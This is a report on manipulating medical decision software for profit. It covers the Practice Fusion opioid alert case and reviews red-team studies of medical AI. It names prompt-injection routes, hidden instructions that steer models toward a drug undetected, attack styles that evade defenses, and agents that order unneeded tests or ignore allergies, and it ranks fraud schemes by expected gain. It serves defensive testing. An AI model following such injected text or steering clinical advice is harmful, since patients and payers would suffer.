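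In January 2020 Practice Fusion became the first health-record vendor to face federal criminal charges. It signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but don't pursue them while the company meets certain conditions. In the agreement, it admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020). The document calls the drug company involved "Pharma Co. X", but Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to its part.

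The two companies began talking in 2013, at first about software that would check patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment. They dropped that idea and built an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release ones. Purdue worried that public concern about opioids had led doctors to prescribe lower doses.

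Practice Fusion's sales staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. The final contract, which took effect in March 2016, was for $959,700, so the estimated revenue was about 9 to 12 times the price. The staff presented the estimate in person and kept it out of the written proposal. They also added a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. The contract stated that the work would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product.

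The finished product had three stages:

1. The software asked the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or higher at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a detailed pain questionnaire.
3. If the patient scored 4 or higher twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire, it told the doctor to record a treatment plan and offered a menu of nine options.

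The menu included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, referral to a specialist and surgery. It also included opioids, and named extended-release opioids in parentheses because Purdue's marketing staff had asked for them. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change, despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

The treatments on the menu were all real, but the menu was misleading because it gave them equal standing. That March, federal guidelines had advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and to start with immediate-release opioids if they used any. People at both companies read the guidelines while designing the alert and left the advice out. The alert could therefore offer extended-release opioids for a patient with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid.

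Because the menu did not name any of Purdue's products, a tester who searched the software's output for favored brand names would have found none. But Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it stood to gain from most growth in the category.

The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared more than 230 million times. At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that doctors were shifting toward extended-release opioids. Its data also showed that only 39% of patients on these drugs had less pain afterward, the worst result of any treatment it compared. Doctors may have prescribed these drugs to the hardest cases, so this is weak evidence about the drugs' effectiveness. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting said that the alert had not had a proper legal review and considered pausing it, but it ran for over two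 more years.

Practice Fusion changed its own software under a signed contract. Nobody altered a patient's record, and a security team looking for intruders would not have found any.

### What the companies paid

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, about $26.4 million of Practice Fusion's payment was a criminal fine and forfeiture for the Purdue deal. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, which also covered alleged kickbacks for 13 other sponsored alerts and allegedly false statements about the software. Apart from the conduct Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case, the civil claims ended without a finding of liability.

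The criminal payment alone was about 27 times what Practice Fusion earned from the deal. Under the expected-gain formula, a company facing that loss would make money on average only if its chance of getting caught was below about 3.6%. Practice Fusion may have thought its chance was that low. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it did not disclose the scheme even after prosecutors demanded documents about Purdue. The employee credited with closing the deal had different incentives from the company, because he earned a commission and the company paid the fine.

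Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* reports that its chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to sell more opioids and that Purdue knew such payments were unlawful. In April 2026 a judge ordered Purdue to pay a $3.5 billion fine and forfeit another $2 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*). These sums are a poor guide to the penalty for steering software, because they also cover deceiving drug regulators and paying doctors to prescribe. Purdue was also bankrupt, and the plea agreement required it to pay only $225 million of the forfeiture. Prosecutors charged the company but none of its employees or owners, according to OPB's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026).

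### Did the alert change prescribing?

*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion before the alert with doctors of the same specialties in the same areas who used other systems. The table shows the average yearly number of Medicare claims per doctor for long-acting (also called extended-release) opioids.

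| | Before the alert, 2013–2015 | During it, 2016–2018 | Afterward, 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Both groups prescribed less over time as opioid rules tightened, but the Practice Fusion users cut back more slowly. After adjusting for differences between doctors, areas and patients, Li and Zhou estimate that the users had 5.9% more of these claims than expected while the alert was running, and 11.6% more after it ended. The two groups might have converged anyway, but that would not explain why the users ended up above the others. Their prescribing of short-acting opioids did not rise, which also suggests the alert was the cause. But the researchers knew only which system each doctor had adopted, not who saw the alert, and something else about Practice Fusion's customers could have changed.

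The effect also appeared among doctors who moved or changed employers after the alert ended and so saw new patients. Li and Zhou conclude that the alert had changed doctors' habits, so removing a biased recommendation may not undo its effects. The lasting effect was smaller in states where the public paid more attention to the Practice Fusion settlement, so telling doctors about the manipulation may help.

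A 5.9% increase is only about 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year, which neither the doctor nor an auditor reviewing the doctor's prescriptions would be likely to notice. But anyone who compared the menu with the federal guidelines could have found the problem on the first day.

### Software that changes after certification

The Practice Fusion settlement also resolved claims about certification, the government's check that a record system has required functions. Medicare and Medicaid paid doctors incentives to use certified systems. The government alleged that Practice Fusion falsely claimed its software could export a standard set of summaries for all of a practice's patients, and that it later disabled the function.

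Dorsey & Whitney (2020), a law firm, notes that charges from the same federal district had led to an earlier settlement with Greenway Health, another record vendor. Li and Zhou excluded customers of Greenway and three other vendors from their comparison because of the vendors' misconduct in the incentive program, which included software lacking functions required for certification. None of the four cases involved promoting opioids.

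If the allegation about the export function is true, a certificate described software that doctors no longer had. The same could happen with an AI tool that passes a bias test before launch, because its vendor can change its instructions, sources or menus afterward. A hospital would need to repeat the test after each update.

### Advertising in clinical AI

Some current AI tools also depend on money from drug companies. OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions using medical literature, is free to use and funded by advertising and venture capital, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, cites the company's claim that more than 40% of US physicians consult it daily. Sacra's *OpenEvidence monetizes physician attention* estimates that drug companies pay $70 to $150 per thousand ad views,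 while UpToDate, an older rival, charges hospitals about $500 per user. At those rates, OpenEvidence would need to show roughly 3,300 to 7,100 ads to earn as much as one UpToDate subscription.

This is lawful, and there is no public evidence that advertisers have changed the tool's answers. OpenEvidence (2024) says that they cannot, because separate systems produce the answers and the ads, and that it labels the ads clearly. If so, its business differs importantly from Practice Fusion's, since Purdue paid to change the clinical advice itself. The company can also revise this policy at any time. Such clauses are common, but because of them, a hospital that wants lasting separation should put it in a contract.

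Even a labeled ad can influence a doctor who sees it while choosing a drug. Doceree's *Ad Placement Policy* (2025) covers messages about drugs, trials and help with patients' costs that appear in response to the clinical context. Populer's *AI powered CDS in medicine* summarizes a commentary in which Nina Singh and Michelle Mello recommend strict limits on targeting ads to a clinician's specific question. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* points out that guidelines for medical journal editors similarly advise against selling an ad to run beside an article about the same product. EBSCO sells a competing subscription tool, so it has an interest in the argument.

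Independent researchers have tested these tools less for product bias than for other qualities. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but a tool could cite only real studies and still favor one company's research. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand selection in consumer health tools. Neither showed systematic steering, but two studies are too few to settle the question.

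### What a supplier can change

A supplier can influence an answer before a doctor types anything.

| Input | What a supplier can do | Usual legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Published literature | Pay for trials and publish the results | Lawful if honest |
| Retrieved documents | Get its studies indexed, or word them so that the software finds and favors them | Lawful if accurate |
| Ranking rules | Pay for a higher position | Possibly a kickback if federal programs pay for the product |
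| Product configuration | Pay to change menus, alerts or hidden instructions | Possibly a kickback; Practice Fusion admitted one |

Drug companies already get advice on the first two. *What Physicians See When They Search Your Drug*, by the marketing agency Precision AQ, warns them that a clinical AI tool may summarize a competitor's three-year-old study because it has not indexed their new one. Getting the new study indexed could improve the tool's answer, but a document's wording can also mislead a model. In a non-medical example from *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), a model chose the best product, then switched to a worse one after researchers added a false popularity label to the worse product's description.

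For configuration, the closest parallel to the Practice Fusion menu is a test in *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) that gave four models descriptions of patients in pain after surgery and asked them to choose an opioid dose. Adding two options to the menu, with nothing else changed, lowered the models' agreement with expert answers by 21 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when the models could look up guidelines. No sponsor was involved, and a longer menu gives a model more ways to be wrong, but the result shows that whoever writes the menu can influence which dose a model chooses.

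Instructions hidden from users can have a similar effect. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 general-purpose models with hidden instructions that favored sponsored products. Adding a short request for a comparison table removed the effect on every model, except for harmful sponsored products. This defense works only if the user can ask for a comparison, which a doctor facing a fixed menu cannot do.

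Varying only the user prompts misses these problems because the documents, rankings and settings stay the same. If a tool favors one drug in every answer, rewording the question will produce the same bias each time, and the tool will look reliable. A tester needs to change one of the other inputs, for example by removing a company's studies or swapping the names of two equivalent drugs, and compare the answers with an independent guideline. The questions should also sound like a clinician's. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but only 66% of answers to clinicians asking about the same cases.

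### The supplier profile

The figures come from the Practice Fusion case. The projected gain is revenue, so Purdue's profit would have been smaller.

| Field | Supplier who pays to steer software |
|---|---|
| Who gets the money | The drug or device maker; the software company gets a fee, and its sales staff may earn commissions |
| Payment rule | The payer pays for each prescription or device, so revenue rises with orders |
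| Inputs | Published studies, retrieved documents, ranking rules, alert triggers, menus and hidden instructions |
| What reads them | A record system's alerts or a question-answering tool, then the doctor |
| Knowledge | Whatever the software company shares, including reports on how prescribing has changed |
| Gain | A projected $8.5 million to $11.3 million, or about $3,000 to $4,100 per added patient |
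| Scale | More than 230 million alerts in under three years |
| Cost | $959,700 |
| Reviewer | Medical and legal staff at both companies, then a doctor who cannot see who paid |
| Loss if caught | Criminal fines, forfeiture and civil damages; Practice Fusion paid $145 million, partly over other alleged conduct |
| Record | Practice Fusion's admission and Purdue's guilty plea, both in 2020 |
| A fair test | Run the same cases with and without the sponsored content or setting, and check both sets of answers against an independent guideline |

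## What tests of medical models have measured

In several published tests of medical AI, researchers counted how often an attack produced an output that could make someone money, such as an unnecessary scan, an expensive drug or a costlier bill. They did not work out who would profit, which depends on how the payer pays for care.

### Direct and indirect attacks

In a direct attack, the person using the tool is the attacker. A billing clerk might try to get a hospital's coding tool to add a complication the patient never had. In an indirect attack, the user is honest, but someone else has put misleading material where the tool will read it. An insurer's reviewer might ask software to summarize a medical record in which the hospital has hidden an instruction.

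The same organization can make both kinds of attack, depending on whose software it wants to mislead.

| Attacker | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or practice that upcodes | Asks its own tool for a costlier code | Writes notes that mislead a payer's audit software |
| Provider seeking prior authorization | Asks a model to exaggerate a letter | Sends misleading records to the payer's review software |
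| Group that bills for absent services | Asks a model to forge records | Sends the forgeries to an auditor who uses AI |
| Drug or device maker | Rarely needs one | Plants material in documents that a doctor's software reads |

The hospice owner who allegedly bought dead patients' details changed a statistic rather than a text, and Practice Fusion changed its own product, so neither made either kind of attack.

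A doctor who wants an unnecessary scan can usually order it. A direct attack is worthwhile only if the AI tool saves work, has access that the attacker lacks, or gives the attacker something to blame. People without technical skill can carry out both kinds of attack, since neither requires access to a model's internals, as the strongest pixel-level attacks do.

### Costly orders in a simulated clinic

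The published test closest to healthcare fraud is part of a much larger study. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked AI agents, which are models that can act through other software, in simulations of 14 fields. In the medical simulation, the agent questions a patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, plans treatment and prepares billing codes. Each attack went through these steps:

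1. The researchers chose a harmful goal, such as an unneeded scan, and wrote a program to check the simulated system for it.
2. An attacking AI agent had up to ten rounds to make an agent built on GPT-5.1 carry out the goal. It changed its approach after each failure.
3. The researchers kept attacks that worked and selected a varied set of them.
4. They ran the same attacks on other agents.

The results therefore show how well attacks that beat one model carry over to others. They don't show how often a first attempt works, because the researchers had already thrown out the failures. But an attacker who tailored the attack to one hospital's agent might succeed more often than these attacks did.

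The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among eight combinations of a model and a framework, the software that lets the model use tools. In the first column of results, the user simply asked for the harmful action. The percentages imply about 30 tasks per goal.

| Goal | Plain request | Optimized direct attack | Optimized indirect attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order an unneeded costly test | 0–70.0% | 24.1–93.1% | 0–92.3% |
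| Prescribe an expensive drug | 10.3–20.0% | 70.0–93.3% | 31.0–93.1% |
| High-cost billing | 13.3–50.0% | 56.7–93.3% | 11.1–88.9% |
| Order far too many tests | 0–6.7% | 17.9–75.0% | 0–35.7% |
| Ignore a drug allergy | 23.3–66.7% | 46.7–86.7% | 10.0–70.0% |
| Handle patient details unnecessarily | 0% | 0–93.3% | 0–56.7% |

In their discussion, Chen and colleagues say that direct attacks aimed at getting costly tests ordered succeeded 79.3% to 93.1% of the time, but only five of the eight combinations fall in that range. The rates were 75.9% and 72.4% for two combinations that used Claude Opus 4.6, and 24.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B also completed only 36% of ordinary medical tasks, so its low rate may reflect failure to place the order rather than resistance to the attack.

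Chen and colleagues think the costly goals were easy to achieve because a doctor could defend each choice individually. One extra scan or one brand-name drug looks like ordinary caution, while dozens of tests look absurd. This explanation is plausible and matches what makes upcoding hard to prove, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. In the published example of excessive testing, the agent was explicitly told to order fewer than ten tests, and the attack counted as a success only if the agent ordered at least 20. Doing so takes more work than ordering one scan and breaks a clear rule. Prescribing a drug to an allergic patient is also hard to defend, yet most of the agents did it in at least two thirds of the direct attacks.

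One indirect attack added a false hospital policy to the description of a tool that the agent used. The patient had hemorrhoids, which a simple examination had shown. The agent diagnosed them correctly but also ordered a colonoscopy and an MRI. In the excessive-testing example, another agent ordered 34 tests for a teenager with wrist pain and again made the right diagnosis. A hospital that checked only whether the diagnoses were correct would have missed both problems.

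Attack success depended on the framework as well as the model. Direct medical attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 71.1% of the time in one framework and 43.1% in another. Within a single framework, agents built on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each completed 91% of ordinary medical tasks, but direct attacks succeeded 30.4% of the time against the GPT-5.5 agent and 81.0% against the DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent.

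The simulation doesn't include a doctor who could cancel an order or a payer who could reject a bill. Several of the researchers, including Chen, have ties to Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the work. Such a company benefits when agents look vulnerable. The researchers have released the platform, so others can check the results.

### Success and serious harm

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, argue that the attack success rate mixes trivial failures with dangerous ones. Adopting a false citation and recommending a dangerous dose can each count as one success. Their benchmark therefore grades the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, with 2 or more counted as a successful attack and 3 or more as serious harm.

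The benchmark has 9,697 items, of which 1,226 are attacks. The rest are harmless or borderline questions, which help show whether a defense makes a model refuse too often. Direct attacks put the harmful instruction in the user's question, and indirect attacks put it in a document that the model consults. The researchers tested 13 older models with openly available weights. The table shows results for four of them under indirect attack, without any added defense.

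| Model | Attack success (grade 2 or more) | Serious harm (grade 3 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had the same attack success rate, but in 64 indirect attacks on each model, Qwen gave one seriously harmful answer and Llama gave 24. Direct attacks were worse for every model and produced seriously harmful answers in at least 64% of cases. For Qwen, 79.1% of direct attacks succeeded and 68.7% caused serious harm, so the two measures were similar.

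These figures only partly support the argument. Because a success requires a grade of at least 2, the table separates moderate harm from serious harm but does not show how often a model complied trivially. Lee and colleagues also warn that moderate failures are unacceptable.

The grades are uncertain too. A language model assigned them, and about 27% of its ratings of the attacks were in an unusable format. The researchers counted those as worst-case harm, which may have inflated the rates. Two other models they tried as judges each agreed with the original judge about serious harm in only 75% to 79% of indirect cases. In the indirect tests, the model has already received the misleading document, so the tests don't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get it there.

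Grading clinical harm is valuable for patient safety, but it can mislead a fraud investigator. Replacing a cheap drug with an equivalent brand-name one, or billing an office visit one level too high, may not hurt the patient at all. Either would get a low harm grade but could be profitable.

### Changing a diagnosis from inside the record

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested a complete application. It writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has COVID-19. Kearns ran 500 attacks on five small, inexpensive models, using three routes:

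- free-text fields in the patient's record
- text attached to similar X-rays that the software looks up
- the user's request, altered on its way to the server

Kearns then redesigned the application to divide the work among several agents, each with only the data and tools it needed. The new version also assembled requests on the server, which closed the third route, where 59% of attacks had succeeded. The table shows how many attacks succeeded through the other two routes.

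| Goal and route | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through free-text fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Change the diagnosis through the X-ray records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Disclose data, misuse tools or replace the report, by either route | 26 of 120 | 3 of 120 |

The redesign worked well against attacks that needed something outside the agent's job. For example, an agent can't reveal other patients' records if it can't open them. But the job included stating a diagnosis, and the model still had to read the doctor's notes to do that. Two scenarios written in the style of a physician's note succeeded against every model in both designs.

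This is the least reassuring result in the study for healthcare fraud, because a hospital or practice already writes the free text and would not have to break into anything to use that route.

The study is limited because Kearns alone scored every attack, knew which design each result came from, ran each scenario once per model, and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the results. Larger models might do better than those tested. Kearns works for a partner of Mendix, whose platform the application runs on, but the employer had no role in the study.

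Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, found a similar weakness in systems where several AI agents discuss a case before deciding. They added one misleading passage to each medical exam question and measured how often a correct answer changed to the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The rate was 21.7% for the most resistant system and 60.9% for the least resistant. Discussion did not reliably help because every agent had read the same passage and none could correct the others.

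For one of these systems, the best existing defenses blocked attacks that gave the model an instruction. They did much worse against a passage that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists. That attack still succeeded in 31% of cases with one model and 44% with another. When the researchers had the models check the misleading text separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, the models rejected it 84% to 89% of the time. The researchers' defense based on this check lowered the attack success rate on the exam questions to between 4% and 7%.

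This defense should help a doctor whose software has picked up a misleading document, but it may help a payer less. Sakib and colleagues assume that the attacker adds text without changing the patient's findings, whereas a dishonest provider writes the whole record and can invent a test result to support the diagnosis.

Hidden instructions can also benefit a drug maker. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used them to make a model recommend a particular blood pressure drug. The model never recommended that drug without them. One version of the instructions worked in all 50 text cases. None of the 50 answers mentioned an instruction, and a second model that screened the answers for signs of manipulation flagged none.

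### Billing questions in broader tests

Some broad red-teaming frameworks include billing among the many kinds of failure they cover. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios written by clinicians, some with missing or conflicting details. They scored each answer from 0 to 1. Liability, accountability, and medical coding and billing were among the weakest areas, averaging between 0.79 and 0.83, compared with about 0.96 for safety and reliability.

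The low scores suggest that models need more testing on billing, but an average does not show whether the mistakes raised or lowered the bills. An average can also hide rare but severe failures, as with Claude Opus 4.1, which averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. GPT-5, one of the models tested, did the first round of scoring. Human reviewers then checked about 10% of the answers, including all the high-risk ones, and found that the automatic scores were too high for kindly worded answers that left out a necessary safety step. All the researchers work for John Snow Labs, a medical AI company.

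The word "jailbreak" can also cover very different results. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had AI agents alter them for up to five rounds. The agents could add distracting details, offer more wrong options or reverse the question. The researchers counted a jailbreak whenever the model's answer became wrong, and the average rate was 94%. This is a severe test of whether models reason consistently, but it does not measure how often attempts to get forbidden help would succeed, since the model was never supposed to refuse these questions.

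### What each study counts

Some researchers mention fraud as a reason for their work without measuring it. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gives the example of a model that wrongly rates a fraudulent insurance claim as low-risk. None of the four parts of the study's security score involves a payment. Two measure how easily small changes to the input affect the model's predictions. The others measure whether the model reveals who was in its training data and whether its stated probabilities match actual outcomes. Chen and colleagues likewise name insurance fraud as a danger but give no prices for the tests and drugs.

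| Study | What the main figures count | Grades clinical harm? | Where money comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Harmful actions in a simulated system | No | Costly tests, drugs and bills, without amounts |
| Lee and colleagues | Harmful answers | Yes, from 0 to 4 | Nowhere |
| Kearns | Changed reports, disclosed data and misused tools | No | Nowhere |
| Sakib and colleagues | Correct answers changed to a chosen wrong one | In one of three benchmarks | Nowhere |
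| Hauke and colleagues | Manipulations that a second model detects | No | A favored drug, without sales or profit |
| Feier and colleagues | Quality of answers | As part of a wider score | Coding and billing questions |
| Pan and colleagues | Wrong answers, privacy leaks, bias and false statements | Partly | Nowhere |
| Eniolade | Technical weaknesses | No | Fraud as a motive |
| Yadav and Yadav | Refusals, altered doctors' notes, and whether people believed them | No | Nowhere |

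### What success counts do well

Testers can compare jailbreak and attack success counts directly across products by running the same attacks on each one, as with the agents built on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Estimates of fraud profits would be much harder to compare because they depend on prices, local payment rules and guesses about detection.

Counts are also cheap to produce. Eniolade asked AI models to follow written instructions and run a full security audit of small medical prediction models. Two of the AI models each completed all 18 runs correctly, for a total of $8 and $12 respectively. At less than a dollar per audit, a hospital could afford to repeat the test after every software update.

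Repeating a test can show whether an update helped or did harm. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, the success rate of direct medical attacks in the same framework fell from 71.1% to 60.4%. Kearns's redesign lowered attack success overall, but five of the 200 paired attacks worked only against the new version. These might be chance results, since each attack ran once, but a developer would still want to examine them. Finding them required running the same attacks on both versions.

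It also helps to check what an agent did, not just what it wrote. In other parts of their study, Chen and colleagues often saw agents carry out a harmful action and then refuse the request. Counting refusals alone would have classed those cases as safe.

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative over time because developers can train their models to resist it. Pan and colleagues therefore generate new variations during each test. This makes it harder to prepare a model for the test, but also harder to compare results from different months.

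### Payment, review, scale and penalties

Suppose an attack gets an agent to order an unneeded MRI scan that costs $200 to perform and brings a $600 fee. With these invented figures, the results vary greatly between organizations.

| Who might want the scan | How the money arrives | Effect of one unneeded scan |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging center | A fee for each scan | Gains $400 |
| Hospital treating an inpatient | A fixed sum per diagnosis group | Loses $200 |
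| Private Medicare plan | A monthly sum per member | Loses the $600 fee |
| Doctor with no stake in the scanner | A fee for the visit | Gains nothing |

The attack success rate is the same in every row, so it gives a tester no reason to prefer the imaging center's version of the attack, although only the imaging center would profit. Sakib and colleagues randomly picked the wrong answers they tried to produce, so those answers have even less connection to a motive.

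For an attack to work, someone also has to act on the model's output. Chen and colleagues' simulation counts an attack as successful once the order is in the system, but a real colonoscopy needs a patient who turns up and a specialist willing to do it. If 90% of attacks produce an unneeded order and doctors cancel 95% of those orders, fewer than 5 in 100 attacks lead to a procedure. If an attack adds a false code only 60% of the time but coders let half of those codes through, 30 in 100 attacks get a false code to the payer.

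Most of the tests also reveal little about attacks at scale. Kearns ran each attack once, but a hospital with its own coding tool can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. The hospital could make those attempts on its own software without being noticed, while ten submissions to a payer would leave ten records.

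The risk of a penalty matters too, because a hidden instruction is harder to explain to an investigator than text that reads like a doctor's opinion, unless that text cites a consultation that never took place. In the studies by Kearns and by Sakib and colleagues, existing defenses worked worst against text written like a doctor's opinion. A developer could therefore block the obvious instructions and report a large fall in the attack success rate, while the attacks with the lowest legal risk worked as well as before.

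Some theoretical work does include payment. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes, in an appendix, a contest between AI tools that bill for providers and AI tools that review claims for payers. It argues that a more capable billing tool would recover more of the money the provider is owed, but also find more unclear rules to exploit. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) simulates a hospital in which coding, capacity and revenue affect one another. It traces each distortion to the person who chose it, such as a coder who upcodes or an administrator who designs the staff's incentives. Neither paper tests an attack on a clinical product, so a red team still has to take success rates from studies that test attacks, and prices, reviewers and penalties from the fraud record.

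## Setting test priorities by expected gain and harm

A red team with two weeks to examine a medical coding tool cannot try every attack. Expected gain helps the team predict which manipulations people will attempt, and the harm to patients and payers shows how much each one matters. Whether an attack succeeds in testing doesn't show how likely people are to attempt it or how much harm it would do.

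An experiment on AI agents that trade shares illustrates the difference. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), an attacker with $3 to spend could make an agent place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000, nearly all the money the agent could use. To profit from those orders, the attacker would have needed capital and access to a broker. Victims did not always lose money. Share prices rose during the test, so agents tricked into buying ended an average of $1,309 ahead of undisturbed ones, largely because of one share. Agents tricked into selling ended $309 behind.

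### From attacker profiles to a test plan

A team can turn the profiles into a plan in six steps:

1. **List the outputs that affect payment.** For a hospital, these might be diagnosis codes, visit levels and approval requests.
2. **Name who controls each input and who gets the money.** Include the company that runs the model, since it controls the settings.
3. **Estimate each term of the expected-gain formula.** Use a range, and write down where it came from.
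4. **Rank the manipulations.** Put those that stay profitable across the whole range first, then those that are profitable in only part of it. Within each group, put the most harmful first. Set aside the unprofitable ones unless they could seriously hurt someone.
5. **Test from the top of the list.** Replace the guesses with measured values.
6. **Update the ranking.** Repeat the exercise when a payer changes its prices, a vendor changes the software, or prosecutors describe a new scheme.

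### Six manipulations compared

The table applies the third step to six manipulations. As before, q is the chance of changing the output, s the chance that the payer then pays, G the gain, k the cost, d the chance of getting caught and L the resulting loss. An attempt is one hospital stay, request or visit, except for the paid menu, where it is one patient the supplier hopes to gain.

| Manipulation | G and its source | k | q | s | d | L | Expected gain per attempt |
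|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital rewords a template to add a complication | $3,638, pneumonia example | $5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.001–0.01 | $25,222 | $107 to $2,262 |
| Hospital hides an instruction to add the same complication | $3,638, pneumonia example | $5 | 0.6–0.95 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.001–0.05 | $25,222 | −$611 to $2,389 |
| Provider invents a treatment history to get an operation approved | $3,000, invented operation | $19 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.005–0.03 | $50,308 | −$1,078 to $1,889 |
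| Practice bills a visit one level too high | $50, insurers' discounts | $0 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.0001–0.001 | $14,458 | −$7 to $35 |
| Contractor tightens its approval setting | $2,850, CMS's formula | $20 | 1 | 0.02–0.15 | 0.001–0.01 | $2,850 | $9 to $405 |
| Supplier pays to change a menu | $3,000, Practice Fusion's sales estimate | $346 | 1 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.05–0.3 | $9,500 | −$2,596 to $1,579 |

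The low end of each result combines the lowest q and s with the highest d, and the high end does the reverse. For the template, the low end is 0.2 × 0.5 × $3,638 − $5 − 0.01 × $25,222, or $107.

All the chances are assumptions, and published tests support only a few. Hauke and colleagues' best hidden instruction worked in all 50 of their text cases. Text that Kearns wrote to change a diagnosis succeeded about three times in four. The range assumed for a template is lower because a template has to suit many patients.

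The first four rows show the minimum losses under the False Claims Act if the government proves knowing fraud. The contractor usually returns only its payment, although CMS could also remove it from the pilot. For the menu, k is Practice Fusion's contract price and L is its criminal payment, each divided by the 2,777 patients in the sales estimate. That estimate counts revenue, so the supplier's profit would be lower.

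Only the template and the approval setting are profitable throughout their ranges. The next table ranks all six by gain and harm, and compares that ranking with one based on q alone.

| Manipulation | Rank by gain and harm | Rank by attack success | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter approval setting | 1 | None | Patients miss care that the payer should cover |
| Reworded template | 2 | 4 | The payer overpays, and a false diagnosis stays in the record |
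| Paid menu | 3 | None | Patients get a less suitable drug |
| Invented treatment history | 4 | 2 (tied) | A patient may have a needless operation |
| Hidden instruction | 5 | 1 | The payer overpays |
| Higher visit level | 6 | 2 (tied) | The payer overpays by $50 |

A team that ranked tests only by attack success would test the hidden instruction first and the template last. It would leave out the approval setting and the menu, because the company that runs the software makes those changes itself and has no defense to overcome.

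Claims that conflict with death, prison or hospital records also belong on a payer's list, because the checks cost little to run and an organized group can send more than 100,000 such claims in a year. The table omits them because the main penalty is prison, which is hard to express in dollars.

### How far the ranking depends on guesses

The hidden instruction's rank depends mostly on d, the chance that someone catches it. The next table repeats the earlier comparison between the hidden instruction and a defensible extra diagnosis, changing only the hidden instruction's d.

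| Chance of getting caught | Expected gain from the hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| 5% | −$120 |
| 2.6% | $0 |
| 1.12% | $74, equal to the extra diagnosis |
| 0.1% | $125 |

A payer could cause such a fall if it stopped having people open the original records. The hidden instruction would then rank above the extra diagnosis, even though the model would be no easier to fool.

Attack success (q) matters less than d in this example. Raising q from 0.5 to 1 adds $75 to the expected gain, while lowering d from 5% to 0.1% adds $245. A tester who has only a rough measurement of q should therefore measure d before refining q.

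One way to measure how often reviewers notice hidden instructions is to plant marked test records containing them among the records reviewers normally see, with the payer's permission and a safeguard against payment. If reviewers notice 5% of hidden instructions, they will find about five in 100 planted records, and the chance that they find none is 0.6%. If they find none in about 266 records, the rate is below 1.12% with 95% confidence.

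### Tests that follow the money

The four tests below are proposals. Each measures a different part of the formula.

A tester can make paired records by copying a chart and changing one detail that could affect payment. In one pair, the second note uses the hospital's reworded template but describes the same patient, so the payment should not change. In another, the second chart describes a patient who really has a complication that the first patient lacks, so the payment should change. The tester should also run each original chart twice, because some models give different answers to the same input. If the unchanged charts produce different codes 3% of the time, a 4% difference between the pairs is weak evidence of manipulation.

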